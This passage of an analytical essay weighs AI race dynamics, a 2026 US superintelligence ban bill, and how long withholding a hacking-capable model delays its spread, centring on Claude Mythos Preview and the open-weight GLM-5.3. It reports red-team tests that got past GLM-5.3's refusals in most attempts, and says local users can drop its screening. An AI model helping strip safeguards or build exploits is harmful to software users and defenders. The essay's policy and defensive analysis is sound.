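The result depends on the numbers. With Grace's other figures unchanged, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and many people who worry about AI put it lower than that. But human extinction is surely much worse than losing a race. If the disaster is scored as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 0.9%. Above that threshold, a player should hold back if the rival will.

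The fatalist can find some support here too. If a rival is certain to build, and a second builder adds no danger, building remains the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 90%. This holds however bad the disaster would be, because holding back does not prevent it. So the case for restraint depends heavily on whether the rival can still change course. Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. With some plausible numbers, a player should put all its effort into safety even while the rival races. She considers all these models crude, and uses them to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

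### The pause bill and the fatalist's replies

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would make the ban permanent and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

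Whether the bill comes too late depends partly on how it defines superintelligence. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, the term includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, that could cover models already on sale, perhaps even open-weight ones. The bill's new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but nobody can destroy weights that people have copied all over the world. A narrower definition would limit the ban to systems that nobody has built.

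Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It would also need the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Trump's own reason is rivalry. He said in the same speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down together.

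Even if two governments agree, each has to know that the other is complying. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but still took decades of diplomacy. The large clusters of chips used to train frontier models are the closest equivalent in AI. Toner thinks features built into chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work.

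But the falling costs she describes would make a permanent ban harder to enforce. At first, inspectors would need to watch only the few organisations that could afford to build a superintelligent system. If chips and training methods kept improving, more organisations could afford it every year, and the inspections would have to become more intrusive. In a passage Grace quotes from *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. This is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause, which may need to last only until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

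Schneier's remaining reply is that he expects the enormous sums in the AI industry to make even national regulation ineffective. Grace argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Her example is Alexander Fleming, who noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, though nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. But a neglected discovery is a poor comparison for an industry that is already spending so heavily. The industry's own divisions are better evidence against Schneier. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that Trump had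 attacked Amodei and other executives, some of the people with most to gain from AI, for seeking regulation.

### Waiting when a rival may not wait

The earlier numerical example, in which waiting avoided an expected loss pL of 20 and gave up an early benefit b of 10, left out rivals. Now suppose that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway with probability q. If the rival does so, people get the same early benefit and suffer the same harm whether or not the first developer waits. Waiting makes a difference only in the other 1 − q of cases. It may also impose a cost, c, on the developer who waits, such as lost customers. The gain from waiting is then:

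(1 − q)(pL − b) − c

If q is 0.9, the gain from waiting is 1 − c, where c is the loss from waiting. A likely rival therefore reduces the benefit of waiting from 10 to 1, before c is subtracted. Waiting is still slightly better if c is zero, but release is better if c is above 1. For a company in a competitive market, c will rarely be zero.

The gain shrinks when there are many rivals. If five rivals each independently have an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only about 33%, and the gain falls to 3.3 − c. But q should be the probability that a rival releases *if the first developer waits*. A rival rushing because it expects to be beaten might slow down if it saw the leader stop. If that lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the gain rises from 1 − c to 4 − c.

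The formula also assumes that the rival's model arrives at the same time. Suppose it arrives a little later, so that people lose a tenth of the early benefit, or 1, but defenders use the delay to cut the expected loss by a tenth, or 2. When q is 0.9, this raises the value of waiting by 0.9, from 1 − c to 1.9 − c. The delay is a small example of Toner's adaptation buffer, and it gives a developer a reason to wait even when a rival is almost certain to follow.

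The developer bears c, while most of the loss L falls on other people. A company that considers only its own interests may therefore release a model when everyone else would be better off if it waited. A law that made all American developers wait would lower q. It would also lower c, because none of them could take the others' customers while they waited. But it would not stop Moonshot from releasing a model or taking those customers, which is why much of the dispute over the Sanders and Casar bill is about whether China would agree to make its developers wait too.

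## How far a released capability can be contained

The benefit of delaying a model's release depends on how soon somebody else releases an equivalent model and on what defenders do before then. In 2026, a developer withheld a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks, and a little under five months later anybody could download a model with the same ability.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

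Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it commercially, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The company said it was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon, so it gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme.

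The defenders used the interval mainly to look for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that they found more than 10,000 in critical software. But a flaw that defenders have found and not fixed is still open to an attacker who finds it independently.

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. It then released them under the permissive MIT licence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that has worked with Z.ai, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)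 that they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

Mythos Preview was about 18 weeks old when Z.ai made its announcement, so the delay lengthened the interval by roughly a ninth. Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or changed the model.

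*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main results of the GLM-5.3 tests that Anthropic published on 29 September. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone would often produce a difference that small if the attempts were independent. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never did. In another trial, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

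Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The simulation did not run any code, so the tests measured whether GLM-5.3 would agree to help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that within days of the model's release, several developers had published versions that rarely refuse.

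Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already published its own assessment on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, and put it about four months behind the leading American models.

### What happened after the release

Nathan Lambert complained in April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the backlash against open models rested on too many unknowns. He returned to the subject on 6 October in his newsletter, Interconnects. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in the spring, there would have been more incidents, but the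 world would probably have been more or less all right. Lambert added that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

His observation is good evidence against the most alarming forecast, that a model of this kind would cause a wave of disasters as soon as it was free to download. It is weaker evidence against slower harm, because victims may not discover an intrusion for months and may then be unable to tell which model the attacker used.

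Lambert also points out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can report abuse of their own services but cannot see a model running on a criminal's machine, so we would expect this pattern even if attackers preferred open models. The quiet month also does not show whether holding Mythos Preview back was worthwhile. The capability may be less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or defenders may have used their head start well.

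Tests published later in October measured what GLM-5.3 can do, not what criminals have done with it. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks, which may partly explain the quiet.

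Unpatched software is probably the more immediate danger. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit publicly known flaws that many organisations had not patched. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit for one such flaw for $20.40.

### How long restraint lasts

The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, limits how long a developer can delay the spread of a capability by withholding its model's weights. A British and an American government institute published estimates of the lag between July and September 2026, using different tests.

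In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, as Clark describes in *Import AI 465*. On 70 tasks that each tested a narrow skill, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. On a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole operation, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

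The lead among open-weight models also changes quickly. GLM-5.2 was the best of them at hacking in June. CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by 17 September GLM-5.3 was ahead. A delay by one Chinese developer may therefore gain little time if another is about to release its own model.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
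| CAISI | 8 July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | 8 July | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | 17 September | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |

The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they don't reliably show a trend. Better evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from AISI, which had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

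Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular tests in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. AISI's results are consistent with this, since the lag was longer where the model had to combine many skills, as a real attacker would. On the other hand, a lag measured between release dates excludes the time a developer spends with a finished model before announcing it.

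In four to seven months, defenders can find many flaws and distribute urgent fixes, but they can't replace the old control systems in a power station. AISI describes a "short window" for defenders, and Toner called this lag an adaptation buffer. If the lag is this short, any preparation that takes years has to begin before the closed model exists.

### What people can still control

Publishing the weights ends the developer's control, but others keep some control, including the companies that host models, rent out computers and build products. Tse and colleagues describe this as the capacity for oversight moving from the developer to those further down the chain.

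Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because the largest are too big for an ordinary computer. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a good laptop. A host can screen requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. A determined attacker can avoid such a host, but then needs suitable hardware and the skill to run the model on it. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

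Small models lack this protection. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These generators are small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. So the absence of a known disaster from GLM-5.3 does not show that open weights are safe in general. The falling costs that Toner describes also weaken the protection over time.

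Governments have more influence over future models than over existing ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. The June order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control, and it worked because Anthropic still held the weights. Neither such an order nor limits on advanced chips could recall the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, but chip limits may slow the training of a successor.

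Governments can also regulate commercial use, because a company with customers, auditors and government contracts has much more to lose than a criminal. A hospital has no reason to build its records system on GLM-5.3 just because attackers also have it. Governments can still limit such dependence, more easily in the first year than in the fifth. But restricting commercial use would do little to stop hacking, and it would deprive the companies that obey of good, cheap, adaptable tools.

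### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous knowledge. It has to do this before release, and preferably before training. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biological topics out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The models resisted this far better than ones whose developers had added safeguards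 after the main training.

Filtering also used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering examined in that study was ineffective, whereas O'Brien found filtering effective. The two results may not conflict. Developers seldom disclose how much data they filtered or how thoroughly, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a particular filter was poor or filtering itself doesn't work. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific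 field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Nobody has shown that O'Brien's result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to work out what the filter removed.

Hacking is an especially awkward case, because people who repair software need to know what attackers know. A developer that filtered out everything useful for exploiting flaws would probably produce a model that was poor at fixing them. Filtering also helps only if the developer wants the model to lack that ability, and Z.ai set out to train GLM-5.3 in it.

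### Whether a capability can be forgotten

People who say that nobody can put the genie back often add that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapon designers, many from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and found that the work depended on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Designers could simulate an explosion on a computer, but they learned to judge when to trust the results by working beside experienced colleagues for years.

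The history of the bomb partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had worked on the original project, yet both countries took longer to build their first bomb than the Americans had. Shortages of uranium and plutonium account for some of the delay, so lack of skill was not the only obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. People would still know that the weapons were possible and could build them again, but they would have to reinvent much of the craft.

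Something like this later happened on a small scale. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the agency in charge of American warheads no longer knew how to make a material called Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The refurbishment of the W76 warhead, which required Fogbank, fell behind schedule.

An open-weight model does not fade in this way, because its weights already contain the skill in working form. A bomb's blueprint is useless without people who can build one, but someone who could never have trained GLM-5.3 can copy its weights perfectly and run them. The copy will be just as good in 20 years if there is still a machine to run it on, though its advantage may fade as defenders repair the flaws it can find.

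The knowledge of how to *train* a frontier model is more like bomb design. A few thousand people hold much of it, and it might decay if they all stopped this work. But Clark reports that Moonshot had Kimi K3 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips. The existing files of a model that can do this preserve part of the skill needed to build its successors.

Bans have also restrained, though imperfectly, weapons that many countries knew how to make. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat,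 but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop one of its own sponsors from building the weapons it banned. Yet most countries have never built them, and no army has used them on a large scale since the convention took effect. The convention only partly explains this restraint. Biological weapons are hard to aim and endanger the side that uses them, so most generals hardly wanted them. An AI model that writes software and answers customers is very useful to people with no hostile purpose, which makes a similar ban harder to keep and more tempting to break.

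A small sample of germs can be grown into a large supply, much as a file can be copied. But turning germs into a weapon takes equipment and experience. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and made nobody ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Someone who downloads a model does not face that obstacle, since the developer has already done the difficult part. Training a new frontier model, however, takes a very large data centre, which an inspector can find much more easily than a laboratory full of germs.
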